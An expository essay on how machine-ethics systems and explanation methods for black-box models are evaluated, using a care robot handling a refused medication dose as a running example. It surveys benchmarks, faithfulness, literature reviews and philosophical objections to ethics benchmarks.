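# Evaluating and Comparing Approaches to Machine Ethics and to Explaining Black-Box Models

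## Machine ethics, black-box explanations and what it means to compare them

Machine ethics is the design and study of computer systems intended to take moral considerations into account when making decisions. It combines computer science with moral philosophy, and Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, count both software and robots as machines. Explainable AI is a separate but related field that deals with black-box models, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot readily follow. It provides explanation methods, which are procedures for explaining why a model gave a certain output.

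Machine ethics and explainable AI have both produced many rival approaches, but neither field has a settled way to choose between them. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (2026), Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan find no agreed standard for the ethical competence of machines. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti report a similar lack of agreed standards for explanations.

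### A robot and a refused dose

A care robot in an assisted-living home brings a resident his medicine, and he refuses it. The robot can remind him again, wait, or notify a doctor. Yale Scientific used a similar case to introduce the ideas of the ethicist Wendell Wallach. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a working version of such a robot.

Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes the result, a small humanoid robot called Nao that walks to the patient, brings the medicine, talks with him and, when necessary, e-mails an overseer. The overseer, typically a physician, enters beforehand when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could cause, how much good it should do, and how long the harm would take to peak or the benefit to disappear. From these figures the robot's program computes values, which change over time, for how far each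 option satisfies or violates three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the autonomy of the patient, whom the Andersons assume to be adult and competent.

Every option has a moral drawback. Frequent reminders and early calls to the doctor intrude on a man who has said no, while waiting may leave him in pain. The robot cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing, because a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out.

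People disagree about the details too. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) reports how several groups responded to a similar case, in which a resident refuses a therapy session. Everyone put the resident's autonomy above care, and one relative wanted a robot that would "motivate but not decide". But every group except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion before accepting the refusal. The priority of autonomy was less clear when safety was at stake.

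### Four ways to build the robot

Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, in *Artificial morality* (2005), divided strategies for machine ethics into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. Language models are a more recent, fourth candidate that does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

In a top-down design, people write the ethical rules in advance. For the refused dose, three lines of code might be enough: the robot accepts the refusal if the medicine is optional, otherwise reminds the patient every twenty minutes, and notifies the doctor once the dose is an hour late. A logician could instead write obligations and prohibitions as axioms and have the program derive which actions they permit. Either way, the robot follows what its designers wrote, which anyone can check. Both methods have difficulty when a resident refuses for a reason nobody anticipated, such as yesterday's tablet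 having made him sick.

A bottom-up design starts without an ethical theory. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes such systems as learning from interaction or from supervision. The designers might collect several thousand refusals, along with how experienced nurses responded to each, and train a neural network (a model with many adjustable numbers) to imitate the nurses. Or they might use reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and shifts towards the ones that earn more points. The system's moral content then comes from the examples or the points, so mistakes in them affect how it behaves. For example, a robot that earns points only for doses taken will learn to nag.

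A hybrid design takes part of its ethics from people and learns the rest. The Andersons' robot fits this description fairly well, because people supply the cases and the verdicts on them while a program works out how the duties trade off. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the arithmetic. In their example, not notifying the overseer scores −1 on preventing harm and +1 on respecting autonomy, and notifying scores +1 and −1. Subtracting one pair from the other makes notifying 2 degrees better on harm and 2 degrees worse on autonomy. From cases of this kind, with benefit to the patient included as a further duty, the program induced a principle. Notifying is preferable to not notifying if at least one of these conditions holds:

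- notifying is better on harm by at least 1 degree;
- notifying is better on benefit by at least 3 degrees;
- notifying is at most 1 degree worse on harm, at most 3 degrees worse on benefit and at most 1 degree worse on autonomy.

The example above meets the harm condition, so the robot notifies. Suppose instead that the medicine only makes the patient more comfortable, and the differences are 0 on harm, 2 on benefit and −2 on autonomy. No condition holds, so the robot waits. The Andersons' imagined scenario for a fuller care robot follows this pattern. The resident is busy talking and puts off his medicine, and the robot accepts that. Later, when a doctor has indicated he will soon be in much pain without it, the robot reminds him again, gets no response, explains the problem and finally fetches a nurse.

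The fourth candidate is a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. The designers describe the situation in words (the patient, the medicine, the refusal, the hour), list what the robot can do and ask the model for the next action. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) uses a similar setting, with a described hospital room and a fixed list of skills such as "navigateToLocation" and "summarizePatientInformation". A prompt might also contain a written rule about respecting refusals, which makes the approach look partly top-down, although the model's handling of that rule comes from training, as in a bottom-up approach. The model will produce some answer even for the patient who was sick yesterday, but it may produce a different one on the next run.

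*Artificial morality* already observed that different strategies call for different criteria of success. A rule-based robot would naturally be tested on whether it follows its rules, and a trained one on whether it matches the nurses, but a robot could pass either test and still treat the patient badly.

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), drew a distinction that cuts across these designs. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that hands out the right amount of money is one, and so would be a medicine dispenser that physically cannot release a double dose. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, they act from ethics and not merely according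 to it. (He also named ethical impact agents, which merely have good or bad effects, and full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will as adult humans do.)

The Andersons' robot is a modest explicit agent because it consults a principle that weighs duties. It is harder to say whether a language model is an explicit agent, since its ability to discuss autonomy at length does not establish that the discussion governs what it does. The literature also uses these terms inconsistently. Dennis and colleagues call a machine implicitly ethical if it relies on an additional mechanism to remove morally wrong options, which would include some systems that Moor might well call explicit.

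### Judging, ranking, choosing and advising

Anyone who tests these robots has to decide which ability to test. Dennis and colleagues complain that researchers often leave this vague, and they distinguish three abilities. Moral judgement is the ability to say whether something is right, for instance that it would be wrong to leave this man in pain. Option assessment is the ability to rank the available options morally, and action selection is the ability to choose what to do.

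Slides by the Andersons, hosted by Internet2 (2017), show option assessment as a table with six actions as rows (charge the battery, remind, engage the patient, warn, notify and seek a task) and seven duties as columns. In the example, warning the patient lowers respect for autonomy by one degree and notifying lowers it by two, while reminding satisfies the duty to honour commitments and is the preferable action. The robot has not yet acted at this stage; selection comes when the program picks an action and the robot sets off to carry it out. If a fault occurred between assessment and movement, the assessment would still be correct but the patient would not get his reminder.

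A language model could judge a request to be wrong and still fulfil it. Dennis and colleagues take the example of a user who asks a chatbot for pornographic images of a former partner. The chatbot makes a moral judgement if it retrieves the information that this is wrong, and a moral decision if it refuses the request.

Deciding also differs from advising. A robot that e-mails the doctor has acted, while a program that recommends the e-mail on a nurse's tablet leaves the decision to the nurse, who can draw on what she knows about the patient. Even in the same circumstances, what a person ought to do may differ from what a machine ought to do.

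Advice can also be acceptable even if a robot could not act on it. *MedEthicEval* (2025), a Chinese medical-ethics test, reproduces an answer from GPT-4, a model released in 2023, about a patient who needs urgent surgery and whose consent is in doubt. The answer disclaimed any ability to make moral decisions, named patient autonomy and welfare as fundamental principles, allowed that prompt surgery might be best, and suggested consulting the family and an ethics committee. A doctor might find that sensible, if bland. But a robot whose patient has refused his tablets has to remind him, wait or notify someone. Notifying someone is partly like the GPT-4 answer, since it hands the medical decision to a person, but it is still the robot's action and still takes away some of the patient's autonomy.

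### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose the robot has notified the doctor, and the patient's daughter wants to know why. The explanation she gets depends on how the robot works and which explanation method someone uses.

Some models, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or the Andersons' learned principle, are readable by design. The part of the model that produced the result is the explanation. Here, it is that notifying was 2 degrees better on preventing harm, and 1 degree is enough. Anderson and Anderson add that each clause of the principle can be traced back to the cases from which the program abstracted it, so the daughter could look at those as well. She could also see that, under the harm condition, a single degree of harm outweighs any loss of autonomy. She may think that is wrong for a competent adult, but she can identify the rule she objects to.

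Feature attribution works on models that nobody can read in this way. It gives each part of the input a number for how much it mattered to the output. A common recipe, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues set it out, is to alter one part of the input and see how far the output moves:

importance of a part = f(x) − f(x with that part altered)

Here x is the input and f(x) is the model's output. Suppose a neural network gives "notify" a score of 0.9. Someone replaces "painkiller" in the input with a neutral value and the score falls to 0.3, so the type of medicine gets an importance of 0.6. Changing the time since the first refusal lowers the score to 0.7, so its importance is 0.2. Changing the room number doesn't affect the score. The daughter would receive a bar chart of these numbers.

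The recipe can mislead even in so small a case. A patient record with a blank where the medicine should be may be unlike anything in the network's training data, so part of the 0.6 could come from the blank being unusual. And if either of two facts is enough to trigger the alert on its own, altering them one at a time makes both look unimportant. Methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP alter many combinations of features instead of one at a time, which helps more with the second problem than with the first.

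A different line of work, often called mechanistic interpretability, studies the network's internal parts. Researchers look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when, for example, the input describes a patient at risk of pain, then suppress it to see whether the output changes. For the robot, they might find that a "risk of pain" pattern was strongly active and that the network would have chosen to wait without it. This shows more directly than a bar chart how the network works, but it requires access to the network and considerable skill, and the researcher's label for the pattern may be wrong.

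Finally, a language model can state its reasons. Before or after choosing to notify the doctor, it might write that the patient will soon be in severe pain and has not responded to two reminders. This is the easiest of the four for the daughter to follow. But the explanation is also text generated by the same model, so it has to be tested to see whether it describes what produced the choice.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output, rather than what sounds right.

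### The vocabulary of measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A simple one could consist of a hundred written descriptions of medication refusals, each with one option marked as correct. A metric is the quantity the scoring rule produces, such as the percentage of refusals in which the robot picks the marked option. The Andersons' "Ethical Turing Test" uses this sort of metric, counting how often a machine's answers match an ethicist's answers to the same dilemma.

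Ground truth is the answer that the testers take as correct. For the hundred refusals, it might be the option a panel of ethicists agreed on. For explanations, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the term. It can refer to the features responsible for the correct answer in the world, or to the features that actually influenced the model.

Suppose a robot learned from a ward where most emergencies happened at night, and it now sends alerts largely because it is dark outside. A faithful explanation of its alerts has to mention the darkness, even though the patient's condition is what makes an alert appropriate. A tester who marks the explanation wrong for leaving out the patient's condition has used the wrong ground truth.

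Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. If a language model scores 80 on the hundred refusals on Monday and 65 on Tuesday, with the same questions and settings, a buyer can learn very little from one score. The model itself may also have changed overnight. Dennis and colleagues warn that companies update their chatbots continually, so a model with the same name can behave differently a few weeks later.

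Construct validity is how far a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. If "notify" is the answer marked correct for every refusal that mentions pain, and for no other, a program that searches for the word "pain" would get full marks every time. The test would then be perfectly reliable, but it would measure word-spotting instead of the property its makers claim.

Explanations raise a further problem because they are meant for people to use. *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, proposed three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task. For example, nurses on a ward could receive the robot's alerts with and without explanations, while researchers record whether the explanations help them catch mistaken alerts. Human-grounded evaluation also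 involves people but simplifies the task. Volunteers with no medical training might read an explanation and then predict what the robot would do if the medicine were a vitamin pill. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and computes a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how far the "notify" score drops when a program deletes the features that the explanation ranked highest.

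As evaluation moves from hospital wards to tests run only on a computer, it costs less, but the evidence becomes less direct. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought tests without people were most suitable when earlier experiments with people had already validated the kind of model, when a method was still immature, or when human experiments would be unethical. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a coarser division between user studies and computed metrics.

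### Why verdicts and reasons belong together

Two robots might both notify the doctor at ten in the evening about a man who has refused a painkiller and will soon be in pain, one because of the pain and the other because it is dark. They would get identical scores on a benchmark of evening refusals, but the second would not notify the doctor if the man refused at noon. On this benchmark, the robots have the same moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs. Only the first has anything like moral competence, because it produces those outputs in response to the morally relevant considerations.

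Reasons also help when people disagree about the verdict. Moor thought we could assess a robot by comparing its decisions with those of humans or by asking it for justifications. He preferred justifications because humans so often disagree on ethics. Dennis and colleagues make a similar case. Someone who would have let the resident refuse can still accept that the robot decided competently if she can see that it ranked preventing harm above autonomy where she would not.

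All of this assumes that the reasons a robot gives are the ones that actually produced its behavior. Moor wrote of robots that could give persuasive justifications, and persuasive text is now easy to produce. A language model connected to the robot that reacts to darkness could write a considerate paragraph about the resident's comfort. The daughter, the doctor and a panel of ethicists might all approve of that paragraph, even though the robot would still ignore the resident at noon.

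## How the two fields have evaluated their own work

A hospital choosing between care robots would want to know whether anyone had checked them for faults, such as an alert that depends on whether it is dark. Several teams have reviewed the research papers and counted how often builders tested such systems and which methods they used.

### Machine ethics

Tolmeijer and colleagues made the most detailed count of the older systems. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with terms such as "machine ethics" and "artificial morality", and kept 37 of about 700 results. They then checked related work and other papers by the same first authors until they found nothing new that met their criteria. The final sample was 49 papers describing 48 machines. They excluded purely theoretical papers and papers in which ethics was a side issue.

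The surveyors sorted the evaluations into four kinds. A test compares the system's output with a ground truth that comes from laypeople, experts or the law. A proof shows, by logic or exhaustive checking, that the system meets a written specification. An informal evaluation runs through a few example scenarios, or just reports that the results look reasonable. The surveyors found no evaluation in the remaining papers.

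Tolmeijer and colleagues write that over half of the authors offered an informal evaluation or none, and that the rest split about evenly between tests and proofs. Their classification table gives slightly different figures, with exactly half of its 50 entries having neither a test nor a proof. One paper has two entries because it describes two systems.

| Approach | Test | Proof | Test and proof | Informal | None | Total |
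|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 8 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 30 |
| Bottom-up | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Hybrid | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| All | 15 | 9 | 1 | 14 | 11 | 50 |

The Andersons' work appears in several of these columns. Their eldercare system Ethel, which oversees a patient's medicines, is probably the closest system in the sample to the robot with the refused dose, but they presented only example scenarios for it. Their earlier program MedEthEx, which advises healthcare workers, counts as tested because they compared it with expert opinion.

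A system can count as "tested" without ever having advised a nurse on a ward. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes how the earlier program responds when a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save his life. It treats the refusal as less than fully autonomous, since the patient may not foresee the consequences, and advises the nurse to try again. Nallur adds that the program was a proof of concept that nobody tested in place with human users.

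The tests also used very different sources of ground truth. Of the 16 entries that include a test, six used laypeople, five used experts, four used laws and one used both experts and laypeople. The "laws" category is loose, because two of its four entries are robots built to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

According to Nallur, so many papers stop at an example or two because checking whether a robot's ethical sense is correct takes expensive and careful experiments. The field instead uses dilemmas as a "whetstone". If the system resolves the dilemma in a particular way, its builders count the implementation as a success. For the refused dose, they might describe one patient refusing one painkiller one evening, and report that the robot notified the doctor. This would show that the program can produce the intended answer, but not what it would do if the patient refused the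 painkiller at noon.

Dennis and colleagues also object to the choice of dilemmas. In one of their examples, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, could save his life by breaking into Carla's house and taking hers. Even people aren't sure what Hal should do, so a program's answer is weak evidence of its competence. Dennis and colleagues think machine ethics has paid too little attention to the basic competence that matters to anyone who wants to put a machine in a home. Examples include whether a household robot will drop what it is doing to stop a child falling down the stairs, and whether a healthcare system will put the patient's welfare above its designers' sponsorship deals with drug companies.

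A newer survey suggests that many top-down systems still go unevaluated. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) sorted papers by where the system's moral guidance came from, how it reached decisions and how its builders evaluated it. Nearly half of the top-down papers had no evaluation, while most of the bottom-up ones had some. Zhong and colleagues suspect that many of the proposals were too incomplete to run. The samples overlap, so their figure does not independently confirm the earlier one. They also aimed for a representative overview rather than an exhaustive search.

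Their more important finding is that, in the papers that did include an evaluation, builders tend to choose a measure that matches the source of the system's ethics. This fits the observation in *Artificial morality* that different strategies call for different criteria of success. As a result, nobody can compare a rule-based robot's score with a trained robot's. Zhong and colleagues note that computing time can be compared across designs, but it does not measure how ethical a robot is.

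The surveys also disagree about what counts as an evaluation. In 2016 Abel and colleagues built a system that learns from rewards and tried it on two problems, Cake or Death and one about a burning room. Tolmeijer and colleagues class this test as informal, while Zhong and colleagues list it among empirical evaluations. Authors don't always agree with the surveyors either. When Tolmeijer and colleagues sent their draft to the builders of the systems, 12 of the 18 who replied proposed changes or extra citations, most of them minor.

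Counting by paper can also split up the evidence for a single system. In 2014, Winfield and colleagues ran trials with a robot that tried to keep others from falling into a hole. A year later, Louise Dennis and other co-authors formally checked the part of the program that predicts consequences. The count treats these as two entries, one with a test and one with a proof, although a buyer would care that the same design had both. For these reasons, the difference between 45% and 55% is not very meaningful. But even a more generous count would leave many systems that nobody had seriously tested.

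### The four challenges

Dennis and colleagues looked for test sets that different teams could share, selecting representative examples rather than doing a systematic review. In machine ethics, they found a crowd-sourced collection of dilemmas, a set of cases about an eldercare robot, a suite of text adventure games and a simulated energy grid. As far as they know, nobody outside the team that made each one is using it.

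One reason may be the work needed to prepare test cases. The eldercare cases would be an obvious choice for testing the robot that deals with a refused dose, but they are informal descriptions that someone would have to convert into a form a program can use. Test sets for language models need less conversion, and other researchers have used some of them. Zhong and colleagues mention two outside teams that used the ETHICS dataset, a collection of written moral scenarios. One tested Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgements, and the other tested ChatGPT.

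Dennis and colleagues then set out four challenges that, in their view, every benchmarking attempt they encountered fails to address:

- **What the test evaluates.** A benchmark should specify whether the machine has to judge, rank or choose. It should also specify whether a correct answer is enough or the machine has to justify it.
- **Who acts on the output.** In the insulin case, Hal decides whether to break in and the machine only advises him. The care robot acts for itself, so it needs different cases.
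- **Which considerations matter.** Designers disagree about this. The Andersons' GenEth system treats a robot's readiness for work, and therefore when it charges its battery, as an ethical matter. Other systems consider privacy or psychological well-being.
- **What counts as correct.** Reasonable people disagree about many cases, so a benchmark should be able to express a range of acceptable outcomes.

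An easily missed part of the third challenge is recognizing that there is a moral choice to make. A written dilemma lists the machine's options and usually indicates what matters about them, whereas a robot on a ward has to work out from sensor readings that it faces a moral choice. Dennis and colleagues want test cases to contain the information that would realistically be available when the decision begins. They also want the cases to be translatable into very different moral frameworks, such as duties, virtues and the value of outcomes. Meeting both requirements with one test set is difficult, and no one has yet shown that it can be done, even for a case as ordinary as a patient refusing a pill.

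### Models that change behind the same name

Even a benchmark that met all four challenges would have trouble with language models. Companies keep updating them under the same name, so a published score can describe a version that no longer exists. An update can change the model's internal numbers, its safety training, its default settings or the hidden instructions it receives before every conversation, and it can add a search engine or other tools.

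Dennis and colleagues recommend that testers record the model's version and the test date. They also recommend publishing the whole configuration, including the instructions given to the model, the settings that control randomness, the limit on how much text it can take in, and any search or tool settings. Where the company offers no frozen version, they say testers should save the model's answers, repeat the test at several dates, and report how much the model has drifted.

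The saved answers can show changes that the total score doesn't. Suppose the care robot's model gets 80 out of a hundred medication refusals right in March and 80 again in June. Ten cases that it used to get right could now be wrong, and ten that it used to get wrong could now be right. The robot would then be treating twenty kinds of patient differently.

With these measures, readers can interpret an old result, but it is still out of date. Dennis and colleagues concede that, for someone choosing between two chatbots, the results may be obsolete as soon as they appear. The hospital would need to rerun the test on the version it plans to install, and again after each update.

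### Tests of language models' moral competence

The literature on language models is younger than the literature on hand-built systems and has grown much faster. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models with experiments, including 2 from 2020 and 34 from 2024. They searched between March and July 2025 with academic search engines and AI search tools, and checked the full texts by hand. They also followed citations in both directions for six rounds, until they found nothing new.

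| What the papers did | Papers | Share of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 | 96% |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 | 48% |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning or justification | 27 | 39% |
| Tested whether users could steer the model's moral outlook | 13 | 19% |
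| Assessed whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 | 15% |
| Tested whether the model knew it needed more information | 3 | 4% |

Unlike the older machine-ethics systems, language models are tested a great deal, but most of the tests are similar. All but one of the 69 papers tested models by asking them for verdicts, and 37 used artificial dilemmas such as runaway trolleys, while only 14 used cases from real life. Fixed cases have another problem with language models, because a popular test set may end up in the training text of later models. A model could then do well because it had seen the answers.

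Snoswell and colleagues are most critical of how the cases are written. In almost all of them, the writer has already picked out the morally relevant facts. A typical item might read: "A competent adult refuses a painkiller and will be in severe pain within the hour. Should the robot notify his doctor?" A working robot would have to pick out the competence, the refusal and the pain from a medicine schedule, a camera feed and a resident's chat with his neighbour. Snoswell and colleagues call the ability to pick out the facts that matter moral sensitivity. They compare the usual tests to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%.

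In their table, Snoswell and colleagues credit 23 papers with evaluating moral sensitivity, which looks better than the criticism suggests. But those papers mostly looked at how a model weighs the features of a case that someone had already prepared, and some did so only indirectly, by changing a detail and seeing whether the verdict changed. By their count, only one paper, on text adventure games, gave the model a raw stream of information. Their figure for reasonableness also calls for caution, because they count ten papers that assessed whether verdicts fell within acceptable bounds but later describe the same criterion as "still untouched".

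By their count, 27 of 69 papers assessed the quality of a model's reasoning, and later papers did so more often than earlier ones. By comparison, nearly 35% of the machines in Tolmeijer and colleagues' sample gave some explanation of their output. Dennis and colleagues therefore seem too harsh in seeing little concern for reasons in the work on language models. However, none of the 69 papers investigated whether a model's justification was the basis for its verdict.

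These shares may already be out of date. Snoswell and colleagues estimate that the literature doubled about every 14 months. At that rate it would have doubled again since they stopped searching, although the 12 papers they found from the first part of 2025 may mean that growth has slowed. They also left out papers that dealt narrowly with alignment or with a model's moral and cultural identity, so the shares do not cover everything that could be called a moral test.

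### Explanation methods

Researchers have many ways to measure explanations. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues summarise two large surveys. In the first, Nauta and colleagues (2023) identified twelve qualities an explanation can have, six of which can be evaluated without human participants. In the second, Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 evaluation metrics, which they grouped into 41 families and five broad categories.

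It can make sense to have twelve qualities. Faithfulness and usefulness, for example, are worth measuring separately, because an explanation of the robot's alert could be faithful to the network and still be too long for the patient's daughter to use. But evidence will be easier to gather for the half of the qualities that a computer can check. The 400 metrics fall into 41 families, an average of about ten per family, so researchers have many ways of measuring roughly the same thing.

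Dembinsky and colleagues regard faithfulness, which they also call fidelity, as the foundation of the evaluation process. But "fidelity" can mean either how well an explanation reproduces the model's output or how accurately it describes the way the model produced that output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that common evaluations measure the first, which doesn't guarantee the second.

For the robot whose alerts depend on darkness, an explanation based on pain and one based on darkness could both get high fidelity scores, although only the one based on darkness is true. This would happen if nearly every patient in the ward's records who was in serious pain refused his medicine at night, because both explanations would then predict almost all the alerts correctly.

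Other researchers have tested the metrics themselves. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that several such studies, covering different subsets of metrics, all found that many widely used ones have limited reliability and give unstable results when the experimental setting changes. They attribute these problems to the lack of an external reference. They compare the situation to clustering, in which a program sorts unlabelled items into groups. One can measure how tight and well separated the groups are, but can't tell whether they are the right groups without labels.

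This evidence is second-hand, and it comes from a team with some reason to stress the faults of existing metrics. The team proposes its own alternative, in which researchers build artificial data so that they know the right explanation in advance. Still, several studies that looked at different metrics agree, which gives the evidence some weight. Counting the metrics could not have revealed the problem, because even four hundred metrics would be a sign of health if they mostly agreed.

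### Too few shared tests, too many metrics

In machine ethics, one team might prove that its care robot obeys a rule about refusals, while another reports that its robot agrees with nurses nine times out of ten. A hospital can't compare these results because the robots weren't tested on the same patients. Two explanation methods can be tested on the same alert from the same network, but the metrics may disagree about which is better. One method might score higher when the test deletes the top-ranked features, and the other when it measures stability. In both fields, developers have considerable freedom to choose the evaluation that makes their product look good.

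Part of the problem in machine ethics is social. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe separate clusters of scholars who confirm one another's assumptions and rarely talk to the other clusters. Few of the papers in their sample came with code, so other teams often couldn't run the systems. They recommend test sets for particular domains, with typical cases and answers that experts in the domain accept. For the care robot, this would mean asking geriatric nurses and doctors to collect ordinary refusals instead of using trolley problems from philosophy. Zhong and colleagues see early signs of more cooperation among teams that train models on data, who now reuse one another's datasets.

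A new metric would help explanation research much less than a new test set would help machine ethics. Explanation researchers first need to find out which existing metrics they can trust, and for that they need cases where they already know the correct explanation. Such cases are possible, at least in principle, because something in the input caused the network to send its alert, even if no one can find out what. It is much less clear that there is a similar fact about what the robot should have done for a competent man who did not want his painkiller. Yet three quarters of the studies that Snoswell and colleagues counted scored their models as if there were a reference answer.

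## Whether moral behaviour can be scored against a correct answer

A benchmark for the care robot needs an answer key, so somebody has to decide, for example, whether notifying the doctor is correct when a man refuses his painkiller. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have factually correct answers, and some think this makes moral benchmarks impossible.

### The case for using dilemmas

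Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, argue that some ethical dilemmas would make good benchmarks. They distinguish three kinds:

- Moral-philosophy dilemmas bring out the weaknesses of a moral theory. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.
- Common-sense dilemmas are trivial for people but not for machines. In "cake or death", a system has to choose between baking its user a cake and killing them. Until someone programs or trains it to prefer the cake, the two options are equivalent for it.
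- Machine-ethics dilemmas arise only because the decision-maker is a machine. A lorry that can take control away from its driver could stop a terrorist from driving into a crowd, but then anyone could hijack a lorry by standing in front of it.

Bjørgen and colleagues accept that philosophers have no agreed moral theory. But they think people can weigh theories against each other until they reach some firm verdicts, known as considered judgements, such as that murder is wrong except in exceptional circumstances. Common-sense dilemmas test whether a machine recognises these verdicts. One of their examples, which is close to the refused dose, is that hospital robots have to make sure nobody withholds a patient's pain medication. Companies often keep the workings of their systems secret, so machine-ethics dilemmas are also useful because a system's answers may indicate which values or theory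 it follows.

They also show how to write a dilemma in a form a program can use. A driverless car carrying Sarah is about to enter a tunnel, and a child has fallen in the road. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Sarah. Each action gets a 1 or a 0 on eight features. Driving on gets a 1 for harming a person and for violating autonomy, while swerving gets a 1 for harming the car's user, damaging property and violating autonomy. The program can pick the better action only after someone adds an ethical theory, so two teams using the same test case could disagree about the right answer.

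### The category mistake

The philosopher Travis LaCroix thinks testers who use dilemmas this way misunderstand what dilemmas are. In most versions of the trolley problem, the numbers stay the same and the details change. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. Philosophers use such pairs to find out which difference matters to people. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley in a 1967 paper on abortion, thought duties not to harm usually outweigh duties to help.

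According to LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the trolley problem can show that a principle explains someone's intuitions if those intuitions are roughly of a certain kind. It doesn't follow that diverting the trolley is right. A dilemma is hard by design and has no right answer, so scoring a response to it as correct or incorrect is a category mistake.

Testers who want a marking scheme anyway usually take it from surveys. The Moral Machine Experiment, an online game about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, collected nearly 40 million data points. One of its creators described its original purpose as purely descriptive. But a month after publication, he and two of his co-authors proposed a voting system for ethical decisions based on the same data.

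In *A Category Mistake* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, LaCroix shows that a tester who wants to know which decision is ethically correct can learn from a survey only which decision most respondents said they prefer.

LaCroix is right about the surveys, but it is less clear that dilemmas have no right answers, since a hard question can have an answer that nobody has established. He allows in a footnote that testers could use dilemmas to check a machine if philosophers had determined that a utilitarian calculation was correct. The problem, then, is that nobody has settled on a moral theory that would supply the answers.

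His charge also has little force against common-sense dilemmas, since baking the cake is plainly the right choice. Bjørgen and colleagues call moral-philosophy dilemmas "less interesting" as benchmarks, because developers will have chosen a theory or trained the system before deployment. Somewhat inconsistently, their conclusion recommends the same dilemmas for demonstrating a system's advanced abilities.

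### What a dilemma reveals about the person answering it

Research on people gives some reason to doubt that a dilemma can reveal which moral theory a system follows, even if we set aside the question of which theory is right. For years psychologists used sacrificial dilemmas, in which saving several people means sacrificing one, and classed accepting the sacrifice as a "utilitarian" judgement. Utilitarianism is the view that we must always do whatever produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally.

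Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that these answers have little to do with utilitarianism. In earlier work, he and his colleagues consistently found that the answers had either no relation or a negative one to other signs of impartial concern, such as willingness to give money to people in poor countries and rejection of the idea that compatriots come first. People who accept the sacrifice also tend to think it is permissible, whereas a utilitarian has to think it is required. A utilitarian should also be willing to sacrifice fifty people to save fifty-one, and Kahane doubts that more than a handful of people would accept that.

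Ordinary morality explains the answers better. Most people think that harming someone is wrong, that saving lives matters, and that in an emergency saving lives can outweigh the wrong of harming someone. Some of the original test items were even less suitable. One asked whether it was appropriate to murder an annoying architect, and researchers counted a "yes" as utilitarian.

Kahane was writing about human subjects, but machines raise the same difficulty. A care robot that notifies the doctor might be maximising welfare, applying a duty to rescue people in serious trouble, or following a rule that protects the home from lawsuits. A tester could distinguish these explanations by varying the case, for instance by removing the legal risk, but that requires a planned series of cases rather than a handful of famous dilemmas.

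### The argument that no benchmark is possible

LaCroix later took a much stronger position with Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. LaCroix and Luccioni, in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. Their argument comes down to five steps:

1. A benchmark compares a system's outputs with a ground truth.
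2. A benchmark for ethics therefore needs moral facts, and testers have to be able to know them.
3. Philosophers dispute whether there are any moral facts, so testers can't take them for granted.
4. If there are none, the test measures something else, such as preferences or conventions.
5. If there are some, the test still can't cover the endless variety of situations that a system will meet in the world.

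Step 3 alone shows only that testers claim more than they can support. To conclude that benchmarks are impossible, LaCroix and Luccioni need step 4 to rule them out if there are no moral facts and step 5 to rule them out if there are.

Step 5 is the weaker of the two. Every benchmark is a sample, just as a driving test covers only some roads. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that rare situations are more dangerous in ethics, because a chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can only lose a game, while a robot on a ward could hurt someone. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that the robot is safe, but it doesn't show that the score measures nothing. At one point they also make the more modest claim that benchmarking would be impossible "with current approaches".

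The remaining argument depends on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what could make them true.

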